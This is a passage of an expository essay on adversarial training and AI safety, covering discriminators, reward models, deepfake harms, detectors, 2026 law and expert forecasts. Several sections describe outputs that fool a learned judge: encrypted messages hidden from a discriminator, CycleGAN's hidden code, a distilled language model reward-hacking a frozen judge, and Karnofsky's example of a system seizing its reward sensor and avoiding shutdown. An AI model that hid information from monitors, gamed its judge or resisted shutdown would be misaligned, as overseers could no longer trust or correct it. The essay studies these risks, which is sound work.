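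Other tasks are easier to check than to do, and a discriminator provides a good training signal for them. Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* uses the example of Sudoku, where a judge can easily check a solution even if producing one is hard for the imitator.

In the worst case, no amount of intelligence helps B. Suppose A draws cats and hides an encrypted message in the last bit of each pixel value, which would otherwise be random. Without the key, B can't distinguish the message from random bits. Taylor and colleagues admitted that this example was less plausible than the copied novel. A GAN's loss fails to penalise hidden messages that the discriminator misses, but it doesn't reward them either, so something else would have to reward sending them.

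A good judge does not guarantee the remaining premise, that the system will behave after training as it did during training. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) distinguishes outer alignment, whether the training objective is one we would want a model to pursue, from inner alignment, whether training produces a model that pursues it. Even a perfect judge would settle only the question of outer alignment.

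### The map that contained a photograph

About a year after the MIRI agenda, an ordinary image network, CycleGAN, hid information in its pictures although nobody had designed it to. CycleGAN learns to translate between two kinds of image from unpaired examples. One generator, F, turned aerial photographs into street maps, and another, G, turned maps into photographs, with a discriminator for each kind of image. A further loss penalized differences between a photograph x and its reconstruction, G(F(x)). The designers hoped this would force the map to show what was in the photograph.

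In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017), Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler trained such a system on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps. The photographs it reconstructed were more accurate than the maps seemed to allow. For example, a white roof with a pattern of black dots became a plain grey area on the map, yet G restored every dot. When the researchers increased the contrast, they found faint variation throughout the grey area.

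They then added random noise to the maps. Noise with a standard deviation of 3 brightness steps out of 256 changed the reconstructed photograph about as much as noise could. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. They also edited a tree into a field in two different places and measured how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, G produced a photograph with both trees.

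The losses explain why this happened. Many photographs, with different roofs and trees, correspond to the same map, so a map with no hidden data can't contain enough information to rebuild the photograph. The round-trip loss still penalized errors in the rebuilt photograph, while the map discriminator penalized output that didn't look like a map. A faint code hidden in the map satisfied both. The lowest-order bits of the colour values in a 256-by-256 picture can hold about 24 kilobytes, which is plenty of room for such a code.

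Chu and colleagues compared the code to an adversarial example, because they could make G produce almost any photograph by adding a faint signal to almost any map. The signal needed got smaller as training went on, so G was becoming easier to steer. The finding shows that an output can satisfy a learned judge and still contain more than it appears to. It is a milder case than the encrypted cats, because simple image processing revealed the code and a better discriminator might have too. Chu and colleagues suggested giving the map an extra channel for the missing detail, so that it would not need to be hidden.

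### Reward models and discriminators

A judge doesn't have to ask whether a human did something. It can ask whether a human would like it. Arbital's *Reward engineering* contains a simple proposal of this kind, to train a learner to predict human judgements and use the predictions when real feedback is too expensive. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind did so with agents in games and simulators. People compared pairs of short clips, and a network, the reward model, learned a score r for behaviour such that the probability of preferring A to B was

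1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

If A scores 2 points higher than B, the model predicts that people will choose A 88% of the time. Reinforcement learning then trains the agent to increase the score. Developers later used the same method to turn language models into assistants.

| | Reward model | Discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from | People's choices between two outputs | The expert's outputs and the learner's |
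| A high score means | People would probably prefer this | This is more typical of the expert |
| New training data requires | More human judgements | Only more outputs from the learner |
| During the learner's training | Usually stays fixed | Keeps changing |
| When the learner matches the expert | Still prefers some outputs | Has nothing left to prefer |

People can recognise a good backflip without being able to do one, so a reward model trained on their judgements can teach an agent to do things they can't. The danger is that this also encourages the agent to produce outputs unlike any that people have judged. A discriminator pulls the agent back towards existing examples.

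*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) made this method the basis of a research programme. It assumes that learning other people's intentions is fairly easy, since most humans can do it, and that machine learning is good at fuzzy concepts such as the difference between a cat and a dog. It also sets a much lower standard than MIRI's, requiring only confidence that each new system is more aligned than the current ones.

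### Language models trained against a discriminator

By 2025 researchers were training language models nearly as Taylor and colleagues had described, but with a stronger model in place of the trusted human. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained smaller models to learn from GPT-5-Chat, which gives outsiders only its text and not its probabilities. Their discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra output for the score. It is trained with the reward model's formula, always treating the teacher's answer as the preferred one. Gradients can't pass back through text to the student, which had long been an obstacle to using GANs on words, so the student is trained by reinforcement learning with the discriminator's score as the reward.

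The table gives average scores from GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, on 500 test prompts. The teacher scored 51.7.

| Student | Before | Supervised training on the teacher's answers | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

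The gains are consistent but small. One student outscored its teacher, so these scores can't measure how well it imitates the teacher. Human raters also preferred the adversarially trained models in more than half of the comparisons in almost every match-up. The two networks still had to be balanced. When the 7-billion-parameter student was trained against a discriminator that hadn't been pretrained, it scored 49.0, slightly below the score from plain supervised training.

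Ye and colleagues also tested a fixed discriminator. They trained it on a frozen student's answers, then froze it and trained the student against it. After about 300 steps, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, quite unlike the teacher's. They saw no such reward hacking when the discriminator kept learning, probably because it was soon trained on the overlong answers, labelled as the student's, and learned to give them lower scores.

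This is one experiment, and its frozen judge was trained on a teacher's text rather than human preferences, so it doesn't establish how quickly an ordinary reward model would fail. For their main results, Ye and colleagues also chose among saved versions of each model partly by whether the answers were an acceptable length, which would have hidden milder cases. Still, the result is consistent with the warning about optimising the Inception score. Updating the judge helps only with faults the judge can detect, so an updated judge wouldn't catch the copied novel.

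A discriminator that keeps updating can also forget. If the student stops inventing facts for a while and starts refusing to answer, a discriminator trained only on recent answers may lose its ability to mark down invented facts, which can then return. This resembles the way some GANs cycled from one kind of image to another. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, filled half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from earlier versions of the student. This improved results by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points and cut the number of times the discriminator did worse than chance from six to one.

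Ma and colleagues proved that the ideal score for an answer is the logarithm of a ratio, plus a constant for each prompt. The ratio is the answer's probability under the teacher divided by its probability under the answers the discriminator trains against. It doesn't measure whether the answer is true or safe, so if the teacher confidently repeats a common error, the student earns reward for repeating it too.

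Other groups have applied the idea beyond ordinary chatbots. *Ultra-Fast Language Generation via Discrete Diffusion Divergence Instruct* (2025) distils a text diffusion model into one that needs very few steps, using a discriminator's output as the reward. *TAD* (2026) trains robot policies from a teacher's recorded behaviour alone. The student's actions change what it observes next, a difficulty that GAIL addressed in simulation ten years earlier.

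## From the warning about forged images and voices to their use

An output that fools a trained discriminator may also fool people. In January 2017 Mallah told Conn that automatically detecting fake news, audio, images and video would be an important application in the coming year. He said that programs that generated video were still primitive but would improve, as would those that generated photographs and voices.

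His example for voices was VoCo, which Adobe had demonstrated two months earlier. According to The Next Web's *Adobe's upcoming audio tool lets you synthesize speech in anyone's voice* (2016), an editor with about 20 minutes of someone's speech could make that person appear to say new things. PC Perspective's *A Few Sneak Peeks at Adobe MAX 2016* (2016) mentions that Adobe was working on watermarks to prevent misuse. Adam Finkelstein, one of VoCo's developers, told Princeton Engineering that Photoshop had raised the same questions about photographs decades before.

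VoCo spoke the new word in a generic synthetic voice, searched the person's recordings for matching snippets and joined them together. This method, which its developers published in 2017, took an older approach and was not a GAN, although, according to *What sorcery is this?*, the staff of the visual-effects site fxguide had all assumed that VoCo used deep learning. Adobe never turned VoCo into a product.

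Goodfellow replied to Mallah that a program might not need to understand a false story to slow its spread. Spam filters rely on clues such as the sender, and social networks could likewise put warnings on websites known for false stories. When Conn asked the two men what worried them, neither named forgery.

### Four faces as evidence

A year later, in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) treated GANs as the most striking recent example of progress in AI. Their report grew out of an Oxford workshop and covered technologies that existed or were plausible within five years. It shows four generated faces, from GAN papers of 2014, 2015, 2016 and 2017. The first is crude, and the last, by Karras's team, could pass for a photograph of a celebrity. They wrote that AI systems could now make images "nearly indistinguishable from photographs".

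The four chosen pictures support a claim about faces but not a more general one, because faces were the GANs' best subject. Faces were also what most forgers wanted.

The 2018 report predicted that forged video of politicians would weaken the idea that "seeing is believing", and that people caught on genuine recordings would find it easier to deny them. It suggested that an attacker might eventually impersonate someone in a video chat. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video conference with forged versions of his colleagues. Police there believed the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance, which would make it a little short of the live impersonation described in the report.

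### Face swaps and undressing apps

While Brundage and colleagues were writing, a Reddit user called "deepfakes" began to post pornographic videos with the faces of famous actresses. His program was an autoencoder with one encoder and two decoders. The encoder turned either person's face into a short code for pose and expression. One decoder learned to rebuild the first person's face from these codes, and the other learned to rebuild the second person's. To make a forgery, the program encoded a frame of the first person and ran the code through the second person's decoder, which drew the second person with the first one's expression.

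Training minimises the difference between each face and its reconstruction, so the original deepfakes needed no discriminator. Other programmers soon published versions that added a GAN loss for sharper detail, and DeepFaceLab, the best-known tool for years, offered this loss as an option. Reddit and several pornography sites cracked down on the videos in early 2018. Brundage and colleagues thought the crackdown had probably slowed the technique's spread a little, at least among less skilled users.

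GANs played a more direct part in DeepNude, an app of June 2019 that turned photographs of clothed women into nudes. Its developer told *Vice* that he had used pix2pix, the method Isola's group had used to turn outlines of shoes into photographs. He withdrew the app within days, but copies survived, and someone built one into a bot on Telegram.

The best counts of the harm come from Deeptrace, a detection company later renamed Sensity, and from two non-profits, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF).

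| What they counted | Result | Main technique |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake videos online in 2019 (Deeptrace) | 14,678, of which 96% were pornographic | Face-swapping autoencoders |
| Women whose fake nudes the Telegram bot's users had shared by July 2020 (Sensity) | About 105,000 | GAN |
| Sexualised images by the chatbot Grok in 11 days around New Year 2026 (CCDH) | About 3 million | Autoregressive model |
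| AI videos of child sexual abuse found in 2025 (IWF) | 3,440, up from 13 in 2024 | Newer video generators |

Each of these numbers measures something different, so they don't form a trend. Deeptrace searched pornography sites as well as ordinary ones, so its 96% depends partly on where it looked. Newswav's *AI nudification tools set to be banned within EU* repeats the IWF's finding as a "more than 260-fold increase", which is correct, but the starting figure was only 13 videos.

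The Grok figure needs the most care. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) says that Grok contributed to millions of non-consensual, sexually explicit images. CCDH's estimate of three million, extrapolated from a sample of 20,000, also includes images of people in underwear or swimwear. CCDH did not examine the prompts, so it couldn't tell how many were non-consensual edits of real people's photographs. Even a small fraction of three million would exceed Deeptrace's entire 2019 count.

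Most victims are women, and public figures are especially at risk. Entrevue reports that the German think tank Agora Digital Transformation linked fifty members of the European Parliament, about 7% of the total, to pornographic deepfakes.

### Fake profiles and fake politicians

StyleGAN gave people who ran fake accounts an endless supply of faces that no reverse image search would find. In December 2019 Facebook removed a network of several hundred accounts that promoted pro-Trump content, some with generated profile pictures. The pictures were easy to recognise in bulk. StyleGAN's training photographs had been aligned by the position of the eyes, so it put the eyes in nearly the same place in every picture, and investigators could overlay the pictures and see the eyes line up.

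Kai-Cheng Yang, Danishjeet Singh and Filippo Menczer used the same flaw in 2024 to estimate how common such accounts were on Twitter. They estimated 0.021% to 0.044% of active accounts, or around 10,000 accounts active each day. This is a lower bound, because the test misses cropped pictures and faces made by other kinds of generator. The accounts mostly spread scams and spam and amplified coordinated messages. Fake accounts had previously used stolen photographs for the same purpose, and a generated face makes them a bit harder to expose.

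Forged images and voices of politicians have so far done less damage than Brundage and colleagues feared. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed 78 uses of AI in the elections of 2024. They found no deceptive intent in half of them and thought the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. In 2024, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and colleagues tested on more than 15,000 Americans whether politicians gain support by dismissing true stories as fake. The tactic won back some support when people had read about a scandal, but not when they had seen it on video. That result could change as people get used to convincing fakes.

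### Whether people can tell

In *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy* (2022), Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid tested whether people could tell GAN faces from real ones. They matched each of 400 StyleGAN2 faces with a real photograph of a similar person. Each of 315 participants judged 128 of these faces, and on average they were right 48.2% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Another 219 people, who were taught what flaws to look for and got feedback after every answer, were right 59% of the time. A third group rated the generated faces about 8% more trustworthy than the real ones.

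Nightingale and Farid had chosen faces with plain backgrounds and no obvious flaws. This is a fair test of what a careful forger could do, since a forger would also discard flawed faces, but the result doesn't describe typical StyleGAN2 output.

A Microsoft team published a much larger study of newer generators in 2025. More than 12,500 people took an online quiz in which they judged whether pictures were real or AI-made. Many of the AI-made pictures came from diffusion models. The participants gave about 287,000 answers and were right 62% of the time. They did best on portraits and worst on landscapes, where few people know what to look for.

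These results do not show that images from newer generators are easier to detect, because the quiz mixed many subjects and styles, while the 2022 study used only selected, matched portraits. The quiz players had also chosen to take part and knew some pictures were fake. Someone scrolling through a news feed has no such warning and would presumably do worse.

### Why detectors fail on new generators

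A detector is usually a classifier trained on real pictures and on fakes from one or more known generators. It learns whatever separates the two groups most easily. For GANs, that is often a trace of how the generator builds a picture. The generator repeatedly doubles the size of a small grid of features, and each doubling tends to leave a faint pattern that repeats every few pixels. Joel Frank and colleagues showed in 2020 that these patterns stand out clearly in an image's spatial frequencies.

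Suppose a detector measures only the strength of that pattern, which is near 1 in GAN pictures and near 0 in photographs. A threshold of 0.5 separates them perfectly. If a new generator leaves no such pattern, its pictures also score near 0, and the detector classifies them all as real. Its accuracy on an even mix of photographs and fakes drops from 100% with the old fakes to 50% with the new ones.

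Utkarsh Ojha, Yuheng Li and Yong Jae Lee found almost exactly this in 2023, when they tried GAN-trained detectors on pictures from diffusion models. The detectors had learned to recognize GAN pictures and labelled everything else "real". When the team instead used features from a large network that had not been trained to spot fakes, accuracy on unfamiliar generators rose by about 26 percentage points. More varied training data also helps, but a detector still has to be tested again on each new generator.

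Forgers can also alter images to fool a detector. In 2020 Nicholas Carlini and Farid attacked a detector that gave a random fake a higher suspicion score than a random photograph 95% of the time. Invisible changes to the lowest bit of each pixel value cut that figure to 0.05%. This attack required full access to the detector, but an attack without that access still cut the figure to 22%.

When fakes are rare, even an accurate detector can give mostly false alarms. If one picture in a thousand is fake and a detector correctly classifies 95% of both real and fake pictures, then among 100,000 pictures it flags 95 fakes and 4,995 real ones, so fewer than 2% of the pictures it flags are fake.

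### The law in December 2026

Lawmakers have mostly banned certain tools, forced platforms to remove images and required generators to mark their output. The main American statute is the Take It Down Act, which Donald Trump signed in May 2025. The act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including "digital forgeries", meaning images that a reasonable person couldn't tell from authentic ones. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Since May 2026 platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The act also punishes some threats to publish, but not making an image and keeping it.

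In the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two bans to the AI Act, both in application since 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without explicit consent, and the other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the rules if the system is meant to generate such material, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

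The ban followed an outcry over Grok, and UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* gives a fake picture of the Swedish deputy prime minister in a bikini as an example. That picture would apparently still be legal under the ban, because the regulation's preamble excludes partly nude pictures that show neither intimate parts nor sexual activity. The AI Act's rules for users also exclude people acting in a purely private capacity, so the case of a teenager who makes a fake nude from a classmate's photograph is left to national criminal law. A separate EU directive requires member states to tighten that law by June 2027.

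Enforcement started slowly. UA.News, citing *Politico*, reports that nine of the ten most popular undressing sites in the EU were still accessible on the first day, and that Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed regulators. The European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about such apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The Commission's guidelines on the bans are still in draft and open for comment until 8 January 2027.

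The AI Act also requires generators to mark their output as artificial in a machine-readable form. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. Breaches carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, as Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Marking avoids the detector's problem with unfamiliar generators because the generator adds the mark that identifies its output. It won't identify fakes from a forger who runs an open model at home and removes the mark.

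### How much of the harm came from GANs

The first deepfakes appeared within a year of Mallah's warning. He was right that forgeries would improve and that people would need ways to recognise them. He was thinking of fake news, but the largest measured harm turned out to be sexual. Brundage and colleagues mentioned pornographic face swaps, though mainly as an early sign that people would stop trusting video. A better detector does little for someone whose classmates are passing round a fake nude, because the picture is humiliating even if everyone knows it is fake.

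GANs account for a fairly small part of this record. They produced the profile pictures, DeepNude and the Telegram bot, and they sharpened some of the face swaps. The first deepfakes worked without them, as VoCo did. Stable Diffusion, a free diffusion model released in August 2022, gave makers of sexual images a more flexible tool that they could adapt to a particular person with a handful of photographs. Nobody has published a count by technique, but the millions of images from Grok alone make it likely that later methods have produced most of the total. Without GANs, face swaps would probably still have arrived in 2017, and undressing apps perhaps three years later than they did.

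## What experts said, forecast and funded

Mallah's warning about forgeries was one of many judgements that people close to AI made around 2016. Others ranked the new results, forecast when machines would match people at everything, or decided what to fund. The value of these judgements depends on who made them and how precise they were.

### LeCun's praise for GANs

On 28 July 2016 Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI research laboratory, answered a question on Quora about recent and coming breakthroughs in deep learning. KDnuggets' *Yann LeCun Quora Session Overview* quotes his reply that adversarial training, along with the variations then being proposed, was "the most interesting idea in the last 10 years in ML". He gave two reasons, and the quality of the pictures was only a small part of each.

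One reason was the discriminator, which LeCun described as a function that learns, without labels, to give low values to real data and higher values to everything else. (The usual convention is the reverse.) A classifier can then use the features the discriminator has learned, as with DCGAN.

The other reason was the generator, which turns a list of random numbers z into a picture. LeCun thought of z as a set of coordinates for all the realistic pictures, and he pointed to experiments that did arithmetic with it. Researchers took the z of a man with glasses, subtracted that of a man without glasses and added that of a woman without glasses. The generator turned the result into a woman with glasses. Suppose that z has only two numbers, the first being 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and the second being 1 for glasses and 0 for none. The sum is then

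(0, 1) − (0, 0) + (1, 0) = (1, 1).

Nobody had programmed the network to organise its input like this. The effect was somewhat fragile, because single examples gave unstable results. Radford, Metz and Chintala therefore averaged three examples of each kind of face.

LeCun was not a neutral judge, since researchers at his laboratory had worked on both LAPGAN and DCGAN. But he was ranking ideas rather than results, which explains how he could place GANs above the network that won ImageNet in 2012. That network was based on a decades-old idea, much of which LeCun had developed himself.

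LeCun's first reason has held up less well than his second, because the discriminator of a perfectly trained GAN no longer indicates which inputs look like data. He was right that learning from unlabelled data would matter enormously, but the largest gains came from language models, which need no discriminator. He called GANs interesting without saying what they would achieve or when, so later events can't really prove him wrong.

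### What Goodfellow and Mallah chose to mention

The January 2017 interview only partly shows what two insiders, Goodfellow and Mallah, thought important, because Conn chose some of the topics. She brought up AlphaGo and Google's translation system because they had made headlines. Goodfellow raised WaveNet, drug discovery, networks that design networks, Universe and the attacks with physical objects. Mallah raised one-shot learning, fake media and programs that turned sketches or sentences into pictures.

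Several of these choices were connected to the people who made them. Goodfellow co-wrote the paper on printed adversarial pictures, and his employer built Universe. Two robotics researchers would probably have produced a different list.

Mallah also told Conn that progress within the field was fairly constant, and that the public usually saw a breakthrough only when a program beat a person or reached some widely reported milestone. If so, there is reason to be careful with any such list, because a year with many headlines may just be one in which several steady trends passed human scores at about the same time.

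When Conn asked what worried them, Goodfellow said he feared that automating jobs done by millions of people would create a few big winners and very many losers. Mallah shared this worry and was also concerned about how quickly systems were becoming more general. He wondered when developers should strictly apply "all of the 200 different types of safety techniques" that people could list, though he didn't think AI had reached that point yet.

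Neither Universe nor the multilingual translator turned out to be good evidence for Mallah's second worry. Language models later provided better evidence by becoming general in roughly the way he had in mind.

### Open Philanthropy's reasons

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, decided to make AI risk a major priority in 2016. Its leader, Holden Karnofsky, explained why in two posts that May. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he defined "transformative AI" as AI that causes a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

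A more detailed definition gave three ways for AI to qualify. It could do all the work of human scientists, without human help, in developing a technology that then drove such a change. It could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or over half of all wages in 2016, at a cost similar to a person's. Or it could drive the change directly, for example through surveillance or autonomous weapons. This definition is easier to meet than that of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), since a system could transform the world with only a few superhuman abilities.

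In 2016, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more. He was moderately confident in that figure and highly confident that a thorough investigation would give at least 1%. He also wrote that he had seen no data or arguments that should make anyone confident about dates.

He first asked whether AI would need many specialised insights or just a few general ones. Deep learning looked like a general one, because the same methods had improved results on many unrelated tasks. One to three more advances of that breadth might therefore be enough for machines to beat people in many fields. To test this, six researchers listed the abilities AI still lacked. None of the gaps clearly required many major breakthroughs or decades of trial and error, and the researchers' own estimates pointed to 10% or more.

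Specific results did play a part. Karnofsky's post includes a list, compiled by his colleague Daniel Dewey, with these entries:

- The winning error rate on ImageNet fell steeply between 2010 and 2015.
- The error rate on the Switchboard speech test fell from about 24% to about 8% between 2011 and 2015.
- AlphaGo beat Fan Hui and then Lee Sedol.
- A single system reached human-like scores on many Atari games.

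Karnofsky conceded that AlphaGo's win was perhaps not so surprising given the hardware and investment behind it. He also listed image generation among the tasks to which deep learning had spread, but didn't name GANs in the main text of his post. WaveNet, Google's neural translator and Universe came out after the post, so they can't have influenced it.

AlphaGo's match was the only 2016 result that could have affected this decision, and the argument would have been almost as strong without it. Open Philanthropy had also co-funded a round of research grants on AI risk with the Future of Life Institute in 2015, before either AlphaGo match was public.

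Karnofsky based his forecast mostly on conversations that outsiders couldn't check. His main technical advisers were Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, all friends of his who were early in their careers. He said that they were not a representative sample and that he didn't expect to convince readers who lacked access to the same discussions. All three helped write "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which came out the next month. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy granted $30 million to OpenAI, where Amodei was working by then. The forecast, the research agenda and one of the largest grants all involved the same small group of people, so they aren't independent evidence that the risk was serious, though this doesn't mean the forecast was wrong.

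In the second post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky explained why he thought money could help. He had previously doubted it because he expected the methods behind transformative AI to be so different that earlier safety work would be useless. He changed his mind partly because he saw a real chance of transformative AI within 20 years, in which case the methods of 2016 might still be relevant. His conversations had also persuaded him that there was useful technical work to do either way. One problem he described was a learning system that takes control of its own reward sensor and then avoids being switched off.

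Karnofsky stressed that the risks did not apply to the AI of 2016, and that transformative AI might well be more than a century away. His organization committed mainly senior staff time to the issue that year.

Nobody can score the 10% forecast yet. Even the outcome in 2036 won't show whether it was well judged, because events correctly given a 10% chance fail to happen nine times in ten. For comparison, Karnofsky gave a chance of 5% or less that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years.

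### Policy documents of 2016 and 2017

In October 2016 the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The report cited the same ImageNet trend as Karnofsky, as an example of progress that had surprised experts. But it agreed with the view, which it attributed to private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away, and concluded that long-term worries about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy.

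Karnofsky's forecast was compatible with the White House's, since someone can think that general AI will most likely take several decades and still see a 10% chance of transformative AI within two decades. They disagreed about how much a 10% chance should matter today. The White House began its public workshops on AI in May 2016, two months after AlphaGo beat Lee, but the timing alone doesn't show that the match prompted them.

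The Asilomar principles are even harder to connect with any result. They came out of a Future of Life Institute conference in January 2017, and LeCun and Hassabis both signed them. The 23 principles are short statements of aims and values, and none mentions a system or an experiment. One is that people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, because experts don't agree on them. AlphaGo may well have made some signatories more willing to accept that principle, but there is no way to tell from the text.

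### The 2016 survey of researchers

Karnofsky also consulted expert surveys, though he gave them little weight. The one he found most useful was *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), for which Müller and Bostrom had questioned four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. Karnofsky used the answers from the group drawn from the hundred most-cited AI researchers, but this group made up only 29 of the 170 respondents, according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). The largest group, 72 people, came from a conference on artificial general intelligence, so they had already committed their careers to it.

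A better survey was under way when he published. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues invited everyone who had published at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, in 2015 to take part. Of the 1,634 researchers contacted, 352 (21%) replied. The survey took about 12 minutes and ran from 3 May to 28 June 2016, so respondents knew about AlphaGo's victory but not the autumn's results. Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute supported the work.

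Most respondents estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Some gave the years by which HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely, while others gave its probability within 10, 25 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The average curve put the chance of HLMI at 10% within 9 years, by 2025, and 50% within 45 years, by 2061.

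A smaller group answered a question about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. On average, they gave it a 10% chance of happening within 20 years and a 50% chance within 122 years, by 2138.

Averaging the forecasts affects the results, especially the 10% dates. If three people put the chance of some event by 2036 at 28%, 1% and 1%, the average is 10%, although two of the three consider the event almost impossible by then. Something similar happened in the survey, where the averaged curve for full automation reaches 10% after 20 years, but the median answer for the 10% date was 50 years.

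The respondents disagreed widely. Those with first degrees from Asia gave a combined estimate of 30 years until high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), against 74 for those with first degrees from North America. Neither seniority nor citations predicted the answers. About two thirds thought progress had been faster in the second half of their careers. But the median career was only six years long, so many of them were comparing the three years before 2016 with the three before that.

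The typical respondent put the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%. The survey also included an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that highly advanced AI might pursue goals that don't match ours. About 70% considered this at least a moderately important problem, but 63% thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field. Karnofsky had moved away from that second view the same spring.

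### How the milestone forecasts turned out

The survey also covered 32 narrower milestones, and a random group of at least 24 respondents forecast each one. Respondents expected 20 of the 32 within ten years, or by mid-2026. The table compares eight of the combined forecasts with later events.

| Milestone | 50% date | Reached | Grounds for dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | 2019 | Pluribus beat top professionals at six-player poker but never entered the tournament |
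| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Not by 2022 | Robots have since folded clothes in demonstrations, often slowly |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time | 2022 | 2019 | AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players, which is not the same as beating the best |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | 2021 | Codex had probably seen similar code in training |
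| Beat professional testers on all Atari games | 2025 | 2020 | Agent57 passed the human benchmark on a standard set of 57 games |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | 2023 | GPT-4 got the top grade in a US history exam that includes essays, but was not tested as a pupil would be |
| Beat the best Go players after only as many games as they have played | 2034 | Open | AlphaGo Zero used about 4.9 million games in three days |
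| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | 2025 | DeepSeek reported a score above the best human's, but on a past contest |

Even on the most generous readings, the forecasts were off by one to five years in most cases with a date. The Putnam forecast was 25 years too late. The only task that came later than expected was the only physical one on the list.

This table doesn't establish that experts are generally too cautious. By 2026, a milestone forecast for 2034 or 2050 can be counted only if it came early, so the comparison leaves out those that may come late. The fairest test uses milestones whose forecast dates have passed. Of the six here, five came early and one late. This suggests that experts were too cautious, but the sample is small, and someone with stricter standards could reject several of the five.

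The errors have a pattern, because one kind of system, the large language model, produced the essay, the Python code and the Putnam score. Respondents considered each milestone separately and thought mathematics was much harder than essays. Karnofsky had warned of this weakness in surveys before the results were in. He wrote that if a few methods turned out to be very general, an average of the responses would miss it, because it would give the people working on those methods the same weight as everyone else.

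### The date for HLMI since 2016

AI Impacts has repeated the survey three times. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions were identical to those of 2016 and 2022, which makes the forecast dates easier to compare. AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

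| Survey | Respondents | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for automating all occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The 2022 figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest round, gives the 2022 forecast for HLMI as 2059.

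The HLMI date moved only about a year earlier in the six years after 2016, so experts didn't bring their forecasts forward much in response to AlphaGo Zero, StyleGAN or the early language models. It then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months to October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, and another five by the end of 2024. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that a small panel from 2016, resurveyed in 2019, had moved its HLMI date from 2062 to 2076. The change was not statistically significant, but it was the opposite of what we would expect if the breakthroughs of those years had convinced researchers that HLMI was closer. The 2019 survey also found that the dates for several nearer milestones had moved earlier.

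AlphaGo or ImageNet may have already shifted opinion before May 2016, but no earlier survey used the same question. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a median between 2040 and 2050, about a decade or two sooner than the 2016 survey, although deep learning had achieved far less when they were surveyed. The difference could be due to their question, which set a lower bar (a machine that could do most professions as well as a typical person), or to their more enthusiastic sample. A 2017 survey by Toby Walsh, with a broader sample, gave medians of 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists, so the later dates don't seem to be limited to machine-learning researchers.

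Portfolio reports that the median estimate of the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in December 2024. The average was 18.3%, because a minority gave much higher numbers. The question includes outcomes in which people survive, so these figures are not forecasts of extinction alone.

### How the question changes the answer

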